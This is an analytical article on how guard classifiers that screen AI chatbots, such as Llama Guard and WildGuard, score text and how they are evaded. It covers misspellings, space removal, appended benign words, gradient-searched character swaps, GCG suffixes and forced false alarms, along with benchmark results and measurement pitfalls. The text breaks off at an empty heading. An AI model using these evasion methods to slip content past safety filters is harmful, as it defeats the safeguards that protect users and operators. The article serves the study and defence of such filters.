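# Adversarial optimization against open-weight guard classifiers such as Llama Guard

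## What guard classifiers are and how their verdicts are read

A guard classifier, or guard model, labels the text passing into or out of an AI chatbot as safe or unsafe. Most current guards are language models that have been fine-tuned (trained further on examples of one narrow task) to return a verdict instead of a chat response. The chat model whose inputs or outputs a guard screens is called the generator.

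Meta, Google, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and IBM have all published guards with open weights, which means anyone can download the numerical parameters and run the model on their own hardware. A developer can then inspect the guard, adapt it and use it without paying for each call. An attacker can use the same parameters to calculate which small change to a harmful text would turn its verdict from unsafe to safe. A systematic search for such changes is called adversarial optimization, and it can fool guards. The search works on the step from text to verdict, which depends on two numbers and a cut-off.

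### Where a guard sits

A guard can screen the user's prompt before it reaches the generator, screen the generator's response, or do both. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the report that introduced Meta's guard, gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. A guard that screens only the prompt would let this exchange through, because the criminal planning appears only in the response. But an input guard stops a bad request before the generator uses any computation on it.

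Most guards need a chatbot's complete response before they can label it, but chatbots display their text as they produce it. The user therefore either waits or sees some of the text before any check. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one solution, a variant of the Qwen3Guard model with an extra classification layer that labels each new piece of text as it arrives, with a modest loss of accuracy.

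Developers train most generators to refuse harmful requests, but adding a guard can further reduce how many they answer. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of Tulu 2, an open chat model, on 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all in the style of jailbreaks (requests written to get past a generator's refusal training). The version without extra safety training answered 79.8% of the harmful prompts on its own and 2.4% when Ai2's guard, WildGuard, screened both its prompts and its responses. The second version, which had gone through safety training on prompts of this kind, answered 2.3% on its own and 0.7% with the guard. Adding the guard also raised the second version's refusals of harmless prompts from 1.2% to 1.7%.

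The second comparison is the relevant one for a generator that already refuses, and it shows only a small gain. The test also favored WildGuard, because much of its training data came from the same method that produced the test prompts. Llama Guard 2, used in WildGuard's place, reduced the 2.3% only to 1.9%. Nobody had tuned the prompts against either guard.

A guard is also practical for the many developers who build on a generator they cannot retrain, because it gives them a safety layer they control. They can change what it blocks by editing a written policy, which takes much less work than another round of training.

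### From language model to score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token is as the next one. To get probabilities, the software raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. A chatbot uses these probabilities to pick its next token. A guard does the same computation, but only the few tokens that spell its verdict matter.

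Llama Guard's input is a filled-in template with four parts: a policy, which is a numbered list of harm categories describing what each allows and forbids; an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant; the conversation; and the required output format. The first line of the output must be "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" a second line lists the violated categories. Each of the two words is a single token, so the overall verdict depends on one token prediction.

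Since the policy is part of the input, a developer can replace it with another. To prepare Llama Guard for this, Meta's researchers altered some training examples by deleting every category that the text violated from the policy and changing the correct label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply only the categories it was given. They then tested it on a dataset that OpenAI had built around its own moderation policy, measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance over all possible cut-offs and has a maximum of 1. Changing only the prompt raised Llama Guard's score from 0.837 with no adaptation to 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and to 0.872 with a few examples of each category added. OpenAI's own moderation service scored 0.856.

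The score itself is a ratio. Write *u* for the logit of "unsafe" and *s* for the logit of "safe". Then

score = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ) = 1 / (1 + e^(s − u))

and only the gap between the two logits matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message gets *u* = 3.1 and *s* = 3.9. The exponentials are about 22.2 and 49.4, so the score is 22.2 / 71.6, or 0.31. The developer compares this with a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. At a threshold of 0.5 the message passes as safe. At 0.2 the same guard blocks the same message.

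In logits, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a gap (*u* − *s*) of zero, and a threshold of 0.2 to a gap of about −1.39. The message's gap of −0.8 is above the stricter threshold, so a rewording would have to lower it by about 0.59 to pass there. Software that reads only the printed word in effect applies a threshold of 0.5.

Other guards vary the recipe a little. Google's ShieldGemma team (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, put the policy as a question, with "Yes" (the text violates it) or "No" as the verdict token, and compute

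score = (e^(L_yes/T) + α) / (e^(L_yes/T) + e^(L_no/T) + 2α)

where L_yes and L_no are the logarithms of the two tokens' probabilities. With T = 1 and α = 0, the values in Google's own evaluation, this is the ratio above. A larger T draws all scores towards one half: at T = 2 the invented message would score 0.40. A positive α does the same. ShieldGemma handles one type of harm at a time, and the overall score is the highest among them.

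A model may split the probability of "yes" across several spellings. To account for this, *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues at IBM, 2024) takes the 20 most probable tokens, adds up the probabilities of all that contain "yes" in any capitalization, does the same for "no", and takes the ratio of the sums.

Some recent guards write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict. IBM's documentation for Granite Guardian describes modes with and without this reasoning, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two guards that reason from a supplied policy to a label. When a guard reasons first, the probability of the verdict token depends on that reasoning. If the reasoning is sampled at random, a second run on the same text can therefore produce a different score or verdict.

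### False negatives and false positives

A guard's false negative rate is the share of harmful items it labels safe, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it labels unsafe. Papers often report recall, which is one minus the false negative rate. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text, so reducing both errors at once requires a better guard or a policy that fits the data better.

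For most services, the false positive rate limits the choice of threshold, because most traffic is harmless. In the part of ToxicChat (a collection of real user prompts) that Padhi and colleagues used, 2,491 prompts were harmless and 362 were harmful. A false positive rate of 10% would block about 249 of the harmless prompts, and a rate of 1% would block about 25. Padhi and colleagues therefore also compute how much harmful text their guard catches when the false positive rate is capped at 10%, 1% or 0.1%, and they leave the choice of threshold to whoever deploys the guard.

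A published accuracy figure means little without its threshold and its policy. For example, Google and IBM both report an F1 score for ShieldGemma's 9-billion-parameter model on OpenAI's test set. F1 combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that were justified. Google reports 0.821, while Padhi and colleagues at IBM report 0.234. Google supplied OpenAI's definitions of each harm and chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the test data. IBM used the model's printed verdict and supplied only a policy on dangerous content, although the test set also covers sexual content and hate. IBM's figure understates the model's performance because the model lacked most of the relevant policy. Google's method overstates how well any guard would perform in deployment, because a deployer has no labels for future traffic from which to find the best threshold.

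Qwen3Guard shows the same effect with labels instead of a numerical threshold. It has a third verdict, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context. Strict mode counts controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. On ToxicChat, the largest version scores an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Strict mode does better on Aegis, an Nvidia test set with a more cautious policy, where it scores 91.4 against 76.0 for loose mode. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 over seven English prompt benchmarks by taking the better mode on each. A deployer has to choose one mode, and either mode alone averages about 86 on the same benchmarks, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival open guard.

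The human labels used to score guards are also open to dispute. Rao and colleagues had three people label each item in their test set and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is unanimity. Agreement on whether an item was harmful was 0.55 for prompts and 0.50 for responses. Some of a guard's measured errors therefore reflect disagreement among people about what counts as harmful.

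### The main open guards

The table gives each family as its makers first described it.

| Guard | Maker, year | Base model and sizes | What it screens | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta, 2023 | Llama 2; 7B | Prompts and responses, in six harm categories | Inan and colleagues |
| WildGuard | Ai2, 2024 | Mistral v0.3; 7B | Prompts, responses, and whether a response is a refusal | Rao and colleagues |
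| ShieldGemma | Google, 2024 | Gemma 2; 2B, 9B, 27B | Prompts and responses, one harm type at a time | Google's team |
| Granite Guardian | IBM, 2024 | Granite 3.0; 2B, 8B | Prompts and responses, for harm, jailbreaks and claims without support in retrieved documents | Padhi and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen Team, 2025 | Qwen3; 0.6B, 4B, 8B | Prompts and responses, complete or token by token, in up to 119 languages and dialects | The Qwen Team |
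| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI, 2025 | gpt-oss; 20b, 120b | Text, under whatever policy the developer supplies | OpenAI |

(B stands for billions of parameters.)

The makers of the four older families differ in how much adversarial text they used in training and in what they mean by "adversarial". For Llama Guard, Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe systems for weaknesses) labelled 13,997 prompts and responses. The prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset about harmlessness. Inan and colleagues describe no training on jailbreaks.

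Google trained ShieldGemma mostly on synthetic text. It had a language model write adversarial prompts by topic, harm type and intended use, then produce harder and more varied ones. "Adversarial" here means likely to draw a harmful answer. The prompts are in ordinary prose, and one example is a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. Human raters labeled the data, and Google used 10,500 examples for training.

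WildGuard's training set covers disguised requests much more extensively. By the paper's count, nearly half of its 86,759 items are built on plain prompts rewritten with jailbreak tactics collected from real conversations. About as many of the disguised prompts are harmless as harmful, so the disguise alone does not reveal the label.

None of the four reports describes training a guard on text optimized against its own verdict. Granite Guardian comes closest. Among other methods, IBM's researchers used extensions of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated search that uses a model's gradients to find short strings of tokens that change its output. They ran these searches against Mixtral and Granite chat models and added the resulting prompts to the guard's training data, which teaches the guard to recognize text optimized against chat models.

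All four families date from 2023 or 2024, and their later histories differ:

- **Llama Guard** went through versions 2 and 3 on newer Llama models. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, as it stood in March 2026, names Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, as the latest. Replicate's *llama-guard-4-12b*, a model-hosting company's page, describes it as a cut-down Llama 4 Scout trained on text and images together.
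- **ShieldGemma** has a successor in name, but *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates images and does not replace the text models of 2024.
- **WildGuard** is still the 7B model of 2024 in the comparison that the Qwen Team published in October 2025.
- **Granite Guardian** has changed the most. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (2026) gives April 2026 as the release date and mentions synthetic training data informed by internal red-teaming. IBM followed with Granite 4.2 language models on August 25, according to FriendliAI (2026), but IBM's product page at the end of that month still offered the 4.1 guards.

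Of the two newer models, gpt-oss-safeguard departs further from the older design. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the developer writes the policy and the model reasons from it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, when developers have too few examples to train one, or when a good, explainable label matters more than a fast one. A service that must check every message within a fraction of a second has reason to stay with a small guard that answers in one token.

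### What an attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the guard's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change at each position in the text would affect the gap between the two verdict logits. Anyone can get this access by downloading any of the guards in the table. Even when a guard prints only a label, whoever runs the model can read the probabilities behind it.

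An attacker with black-box access can only submit text and read the classifier's reply, which may include a score or only a verdict. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and a rewording lowers the invented message's score from 0.31 to 0.28. The verdict is "unsafe" both times, so only an attacker who sees the scores can tell that the change helped.

A moderation endpoint is a hosted service that returns a verdict or a score and whose weights are private, so users normally have only black-box access. According to Inan and colleagues, in 2023 OpenAI's endpoint returned a probability and a yes-or-no label for each category, Google's Perspective API returned probabilities, and Microsoft's Azure service returned a severity level on a coarse integer scale.

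Many deployments fall between these cases. A company may run Llama Guard with its own policy, an unpublished threshold and further fine-tuning. An attacker can download and study the public model but cannot see the company's changes, or tell from a refusal whether it came from the guard or the generator.

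## How earlier toxicity filters such as Perspective API were evaded

News sites and social networks used classifiers to find abusive comments years before chatbots had guards, and researchers soon found ways to fool these classifiers. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. A website sent Perspective a comment and got back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The model stayed on Google's servers, so an attacker had only black-box access.

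### Misspelled insults in 2017

Perspective opened in February 2017 with a web page where anyone could type a phrase and see its toxicity score. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine of the page's example phrases and edited the insults by hand, misspelling them or inserting punctuation or spaces. On February 24, misspelling one word cut the score of a remark about climate change from 84% to 20%. The average score across the nine phrases fell from 85% to 14%, although a person could still read the insults.

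Nine hand-picked phrases are not enough to estimate how often such edits work. Perspective detected randomly misspelled insults fairly well, so an attacker had to try different versions and check their scores. But an edit that worked on a word in one phrase tended to work on that word in others, so an attacker could collect successful edits in a dictionary and reuse them.

Perspective also gave high scores to harmless phrases. When Hosseini and colleagues negated the nine phrases by adding "not", the average score fell only to 76%. Both errors fit the model's design at the time. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano, 2018) describes classifiers trained on "bag-of-words" features, which record the words in a comment but not their order. Such a model can miss an insult with an unfamiliar spelling, and can react to a familiar insult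 regardless of the rest of the sentence.

### Correcting the text before scoring

Hosseini and colleagues suggested training the model on misspelled insults, but doubted that any training set could cover every variant of every word. They also suggested checking spelling before scoring, which could cause more false alarms, and temporarily blocking users who repeatedly submit toxic text.

Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano developed the idea of normalizing, or correcting, the text before scoring it. Their filter searches each comment for approximate matches to a list of toxic words, allowing for look-alike characters, repeated letters and stray punctuation. It replaces each match with the plain spelling, then passes the corrected comment to Perspective for scoring.

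They tested the filter on 24 toxic comments from Perspective's website, generating 1,000 disguised versions of each at a lighter and a heavier level of distortion. Without the filter, Perspective's average score fell below 0.5 for 18 of the 24 comments at the lighter level and 22 at the heavier one. With the filter, the average was within 0.03 of the original score for 21 comments at the lighter level and 20 at the heavier one, and the largest remaining gap was 0.26. Processing took about twice as long with the filter.

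The test favored the filter because the researchers built its word list from the same 24 comments and disguised the words in ways it was designed to undo. They left harder disguises, such as swapped letters, to future work. An attacker who knows how the filter works can use one of those, or an insult that is not on the list. Normalization is an easy defense against common disguises, but it reverses only the changes its designers expected.

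### Seven hate-speech detectors in 2018

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) showed in *All You Need is "Love"* that other detectors had the same problem as Perspective. They rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors from earlier research and applied six automatic changes to the hateful texts in the test data. Five of the detectors processed text as words, and two as short runs of characters. The table gives F1 scores on hateful text for one detector of each kind. "Retrained" means that the researchers added texts with the same type of change to the training data.

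| Change to the text | Character-based | Character-based, retrained | Word-based | Word-based, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Typos | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces added | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words appended | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
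| Words typical of harmless text appended | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

A word-based detector has a fixed vocabulary and treats everything outside it as the same unknown word. Removing the spaces from a comment turns the whole comment into one unknown word, which gives the detector no information about its content. Retraining does not help, because the next comment is a different long string. A character-based detector still recognizes most of the character sequences in the comment.

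Appended words made both kinds of detector perform worse. Gröndahl and colleagues explain that a classifier weighs the text as a whole, even though one hateful part is enough to make a comment hateful. Enough harmless material can therefore outweigh the hateful part, and they argue that this applies in principle to any text classifier. Retraining recovered most of the loss, but only against the kind of padding used in training.

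The researchers then removed the spaces and appended a single friendly word. This reduced the F1 scores of all five word-based detectors to 0.01 or less and those of the character-based ones from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. It also lowered Perspective's scores for the nine 2017 phrases to between 0.15 and 0.37, within the range it labeled unlikely to be toxic (up to 0.40). The researchers did not test whether people could still read the altered text easily, and they acknowledged that removing spaces makes reading harder.

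### From an open classifier to a closed one

The 2017 attackers used Perspective's scores to guide their edits, and the 2018 attackers used simple recipes that needed no access to a model. In *White-to-Black* (2019), Gil, Chai and colleagues instead optimized edits against a classifier whose weights they had, then tried the resulting attack on Perspective.

They began by training their own toxicity classifier, which they called the source model. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had released about 160,000 labeled comments from Wikipedia discussions for a public competition. The source model read these comments character by character and performed about as well as the top competition entries. Its area under the ROC curve was 96.5%, meaning it would score a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one 96.5% of the time.

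Because they had the source model's weights, the researchers could use gradients to estimate which single-character swap would most lower the toxicity score it gave. They ran this search on 13,815 toxic comments. For each swap, they recorded the text before the change, the character's position and its replacement.

They then trained a second network on these records. Given a toxic comment, it predicts which character to replace and with what, so it imitates the search without computing gradients. On the source model, the network needed about 5 swaps per comment on average, compared with 4.5 and 4.6 for two versions of the gradient search and 56 for random swapping. It was also 19 to 39 times as fast as the two gradient searches.

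Gil and colleagues tested the network on Perspective using 136 toxic comments chosen at random from their validation data. It edited each comment until the source model's score fell below 0.5, without using Perspective's scores. The average Perspective score fell from 0.9 to 0.67 after an average of five swaps. The researchers counted scores above 0.7 as toxic, scores below 0.3 as non-toxic and everything between as uncertain. By this measure, 42% of the comments moved from toxic to uncertain or non-toxic.

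That figure depends on the threshold. A comment whose score dropped from 0.75 to 0.65 counts as a success, although a website with a threshold of 0.5 would still have blocked it. The researchers edited each comment until it fooled the source model, but more than half of the edited comments did not fool Perspective.

Five annotators judged a sample of 150 sentences to check whether the edited comments were still toxic. They labeled 87.6% of the attacked sentences as toxic, compared with 89.8% of the unedited toxic ones. The attacked sentences came from a version of the network that made more swaps on average than the one used on Perspective, so the 87.6% figure probably does not overstate how often the comments edited for Perspective stayed toxic.

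Among these attacks on Perspective, this was the first to transfer from an open classifier to the closed one. It worked without Perspective's weights because Alphabet had published comments similar to Perspective's training data. The researchers trained on these comments because models that learn from similar data can make similar mistakes. Blocking users after repeated failures would do little against such an attack, since the attacker tests comments on the open classifier and submits only the finished one.

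*TextBugger* (2018) had already reported that texts optimized against offline models could fool several commercial text-analysis services, and toxicity detection was one of its tasks. An attacker also does not need public training data. *Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026) describes work by Jain and colleagues, who sent unlabeled text to Perspective, trained a stand-in model on the scores it returned, and optimized against the stand-in.

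### How Perspective changed

Jigsaw was updating Perspective throughout this period. Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano compared scores from February and September 2017 and found that toxic comments scored higher in September. Negated insults scored lower, but still above 50%.

By 2018 the original misspellings had lost most of their effect. When Gröndahl and colleagues resubmitted the nine phrases with the 2017 edits, the average score was 0.72, up from 0.14, and only one phrase scored below 0.5. Kahu and Ahuja (2025) also got high scores for the 2017 examples in *All You Need is "Leet"*. They posted the paper in 2025 but probably ran the test around 2019, since the paper describes a class project and its web references date from that year.

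The updates handled known examples better than the underlying weakness, and in both studies new edits still worked on the updated model. Kahu and Ahuja used simple changes to characters and spacing to move up to about 80% of 20,705 hateful tweets out of Perspective's toxic range. Their headline figure of 86.8% also includes tweets so distorted that Perspective returned no score, which a website could hold for human review.

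Jigsaw then switched to a model that processes text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, instead of using a fixed vocabulary. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the model considers blocks of one to four bytes at each position and learns how much weight to give each block size. A misspelled insult shares most of its bytes with the correct spelling, so the model has more information than one that treats the misspelling as an unknown word. Lees and colleagues report that it matched or beat strong alternatives on several robustness tests, including one with deliberately disguised comments.

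This agrees with the 2018 finding that character-based detectors resist simple edits better than word-based ones. But the source model in *White-to-Black* also read single characters, and about five well-chosen swaps were enough to fool it. Reading text in smaller units helps much more against edits made without knowledge of the model than against edits optimized on it. Lees and colleagues describe the work on adversarial text as ongoing.

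In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) built a benchmark of toxic language that detectors tend to miss, and found that Perspective had serious shortcomings in several of the benchmark's categories after the 2022 update. Alexiou and Mertoguno report that Perspective still gave high scores to negated insults. Their remedy, like the normalization filter, corrects one known type of error. It finds the part of a sentence that "not" applies to and, if that part is toxic, replaces its score with one minus that score.

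### The end of the service

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included *The New York Times*. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the last day of service is December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

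*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 29 papers that used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Toxic text that evaded Perspective could therefore remain in a model's training data, or make a model look safer than it was.

Because of the closure, nobody can check the attack results by repeating the tests. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers, and retraining could change its scores considerably. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version and found 49% fewer labeled toxic. The 42% in *White-to-Black* therefore describes Perspective as it was when the researchers tested it. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, but nobody can use them to find out how it would have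 scored an edited comment. With an open guard, anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can run the same attack on the same model years later.

### What is different about guards built on language models

Perspective scored a short text in isolation, whereas a guard such as Llama Guard takes the whole conversation as input and is built on a model pretrained on large and varied text. This should help it handle negation and recover a misspelled word from context. Most such guards split an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces from their vocabulary, so removing the spaces between words does not produce a single unknown word. However, Lees and colleagues point out that fixed vocabularies of word pieces are also vulnerable to misspellings and disguised text.

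Guard classifiers also screen for different content than earlier toxicity filters. Toxic comments often contain a recognizable insult, which is why attackers edited the insult and the normalization filter could look for it. A request for help with a crime can be polite and use only ordinary words, so a list of forbidden words is of little use against it. Normalization can still remove look-alike characters and stray punctuation before the guard classifies the text.

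An insult disguised to evade a toxicity filter succeeds if a person can still read it, whereas a prompt disguised to evade a guard must still make sense to the generator. Even then, the generator may refuse the request.

Attackers also have better access to open-weight guards than to Perspective, for which Gil and colleagues had to build a stand-in. If a company runs a published guard unchanged, an attacker can work directly on a copy of it.

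## What counts as defeating a guard

"Bypassing" a guard can mean several different things. The guard may have missed a jailbreak written for the chat model, an edit may have changed the guard's verdict from unsafe to safe without producing anything harmful, or a user may have received harmful instructions. The term can also cover attacks that make a guard block harmless text, and edits so heavy that they remove the harmful request.

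### Jailbreaks and direct attacks

A jailbreak targets the generator, and its author may not know that a guard is present. If the guard labels the jailbreak safe, that is an ordinary misclassification. In a direct attack, someone optimizes the text against the guard by testing changes and keeping those that lower its "unsafe" score.

An attacker can use GCG against either the guard or the model it protects, because the search works on any model whose gradients the attacker can compute. A guard's accuracy on "GCG prompts" therefore means little unless the reader knows which model the search targeted.

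*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) compared several guards with its own system, in which chat models debate whether a response breaks a policy. One test used 100 GCG prompts, each paired with a response from Llama-2-7B, an older Meta chat model. Three people labeled whether each response was harmful. WildGuard classified 89 of the 100 pairs correctly, and all 11 errors were harmless responses it flagged as harmful. Some of those errors may reflect disputed labels, since all three people agreed on only 80 pairs.

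This is a good result against jailbreaks, but it does not measure resistance to direct attack, because the prompts targeted chat models, not WildGuard. WildGuard could also read the response, which may reveal a request that the prompt disguises. The sample is also small, since the reported accuracy, recall and F1 together imply that only 40 of the responses were harmful. With no misses in 40, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%.

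In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also distinguish test data aimed at chat models from test data aimed at guards. They describe JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, as the first kind. When they refined suffixes (strings added to the end of a text) to get past guards, WildGuard passed an average of 19.8% of the harmful texts it had previously flagged. The two tests used different texts, so the difference in results does not show how much targeting the guards helped.

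Guards can also fail badly without adversarial optimization. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

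Accuracy exaggerates the drop for some guards, because the two sets contain different proportions of harmful prompts. Young's totals imply that 800 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmful, compared with 135 of the 145 new ones. A guard that labels almost everything safe therefore scores worse on the new set even if it detects harm equally well in both. The last two columns of the table correct for this. The ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

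| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 caught about the same small share of both sets, so its lower accuracy comes mostly from the change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. These figures are approximate because the harmless prompts in Young's list of sources sum to 100 more than the stated total.

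Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results cannot prove it. The new prompts may instead be harder, or some of their labels may be wrong. One of Young's example new prompts is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which many people would consider harmless. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles expected to succeed, and gives a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points for that set.

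ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy on the full set ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on which of seven instruction templates surrounded the prompt. A guard can therefore have a high miss rate without being attacked directly, and a low miss rate on jailbreaks doesn't show that it would withstand a direct attack.

### A changed verdict and a harmful answer

After a prompt gets past the guard, the generator still has to give a harmful answer, and any guard on the response has to let that answer through. Kang and colleagues' 19.8% figure measures only changed verdicts, so it doesn't show how many of those texts would have drawn a harmful answer from a chat model.

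Even formal definitions can blur these steps. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, describe "residual risk" in words as the probability that a model generates harmful content and the guard then accepts it. Their formula, however, is

P(guard accepts the output | the output is harmful)

which is the false negative rate. Suppose a chat model writes harmful responses to 2 of 100 requests and the guard accepts one of them. The formula gives 50%, while the description gives 1%. The 50% describes the guard, and the 1% describes the whole service.

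The same care applies when combining a prompt guard with a generator. Suppose the guard misses 54% of a set of attacked prompts, and the generator would answer 30% of those same prompts if it received them all. The combined success rate is

P(guard passes and generator answers) = P(guard passes) × P(generator answers | guard passes)

If the two events are independent, the generator answers 30% of the prompts that reach it, so the result is 0.54 × 0.30 = 0.162, or about 16%.

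If the guard's and generator's decisions aren't independent, the same two rates are consistent with an attack success rate anywhere from 0% to 30%. The success rate is 0% if the guard blocks every prompt that the generator would answer, and 30% if it passes all of them, in which case the generator answers 56% of the prompts it receives.

The WildGuard tests on Tulu 2 suggest that, in practice, a guard and the model it protects can fail on the same prompts. Adding the guard to the version without extra safety training left only about 3% of its harmful answers. The safety-trained version gave few harmful answers to begin with, but about 30% of them remained after the guard was added. The prompts that got past the safety training seem to have been unusually hard for the guard too, although the 30% is based on only about 14 of 46 prompts.

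The calculation changes again if an attacker optimizes one text against both models. The 54% and 30% might come from separate tests, one with texts optimized against the guard and one with jailbreaks optimized against the generator. Neither rate would then apply to a text that must both evade the guard and jailbreak the generator.

The combined attack could do worse than 16% because its two goals can conflict. An edit that lowers the guard's score may make the request unclear to the generator, and wording that gets the generator to comply may raise the guard's score. Fewer texts meet both goals than meet either one, so the search may run out of time before finding any.

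The attack could also do better, because the search can reject every text that fools only one of the models. The same change may affect both models, especially if they share a base model. For instance, a company could use the original Llama Guard, a fine-tuned Llama 2, to screen prompts for a Llama 2 chat model. The combined rate could even exceed 30%, because that figure is a limit only for the prompts used to measure it.

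Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 16.2% chance of success, five attempts would give about a 59% chance of at least one harmful answer. Attempts at the same request are rarely independent, so the real figure could be much lower.

If a guard on the response missed 20% of the harmful answers that reached it, independently of the earlier steps, the 16.2% would fall to about 3.2%. The attacker can influence the response only through the prompt, so this guard is harder to attack directly.

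### Evasion and forced false alarms

Evasion lowers the score of harmful text until the guard passes it. An attacker can also raise the score of harmless text until the guard blocks it. This lets no harmful content through, but it denies some users the service. For example, an attacker could plant a string in a web page so that a guard blocks any conversation in which the chatbot retrieves that page. An altered image could do the same.

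Lowering a guard's threshold makes evasion harder but false alarms easier to force, and raising it does the reverse. Suppose a harmful text's "unsafe" logit is 2 higher than its "safe" logit, and a harmless text's "unsafe" logit is 3 lower. At a threshold of 0.5, where the two logits are equal, an attacker must lower the harmful text's gap by 2 to evade the guard or raise the harmless text's gap by 3 to force a false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 increases the first distance by about 1.39, to 3.39, and reduces the second by the same amount, to 1.61.

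Kumar and colleagues of the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI propose that any reduction in missed harm must bring either more false alarms or less useful output. This fits adjusting a fixed guard's threshold, but not necessarily switching to a more accurate guard.

The next table gives the error counts derived from Suleymanov and colleagues' results on the 100 GCG pairs, because accuracy alone does not show which kind of error a guard makes.

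| Guard | Accuracy | Harmful responses missed (of 40) | Harmless responses flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20b | 90% | 4 | 6 |
| WildGuard | 89% | 0 | 11 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 5 | 19 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 34 | 16 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 2 | 51 |

ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 have almost the same accuracy, but ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful responses, while Llama Guard 3 flagged nearly everything, including most of the harmless responses.

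Nobody designed the prompts to cause these false alarms. Suleymanov and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 the prompt and response as a single block of text, so it may have reacted to the harmful request even when the response was harmless. A guard that screens prompts should flag such a request, but one that screens responses should not flag a refusal. Testers must therefore specify which text the guard had to judge before they can count errors of either kind.

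### Edits that keep the meaning and edits that destroy it

A "safe" verdict on an edited text is an error only if the text is still harmful. Suppose an attacker changes words in a question about stealing a tiger from a zoo until it is about seeing one there. The guard's verdict changes from unsafe to safe, and both verdicts are correct. A test that keeps the original label for the edited text would wrongly record an evasion.

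Counting edited prompts that are no longer harmful can inflate a reported result. Suppose a guard labels 54 of 100 edited prompts safe, but 14 of those 54 no longer ask for anything harmful. The guard has missed 40 of the 86 prompts that are still harmful, so its false negative rate is 47%, not 54%.

Adding a suffix leaves the original request in place, so it is less likely than swapping words to change what the prompt asks for. But the suffix can confuse the generator or distract it from the request. Reading the edited prompt is a poor way to predict how the generator will respond. A chat model may understand a request written in a cipher that most people can't read, yet give a useless response to a misspelled request that a person would understand.

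An edit that gets a harmful response past a response guard achieves little if the user can no longer understand or use the response. For example, the edit may change quantities or steps that the instructions depend on. Checking that the topic is unchanged is not enough to judge whether the response is still usable.

### Three hard cases

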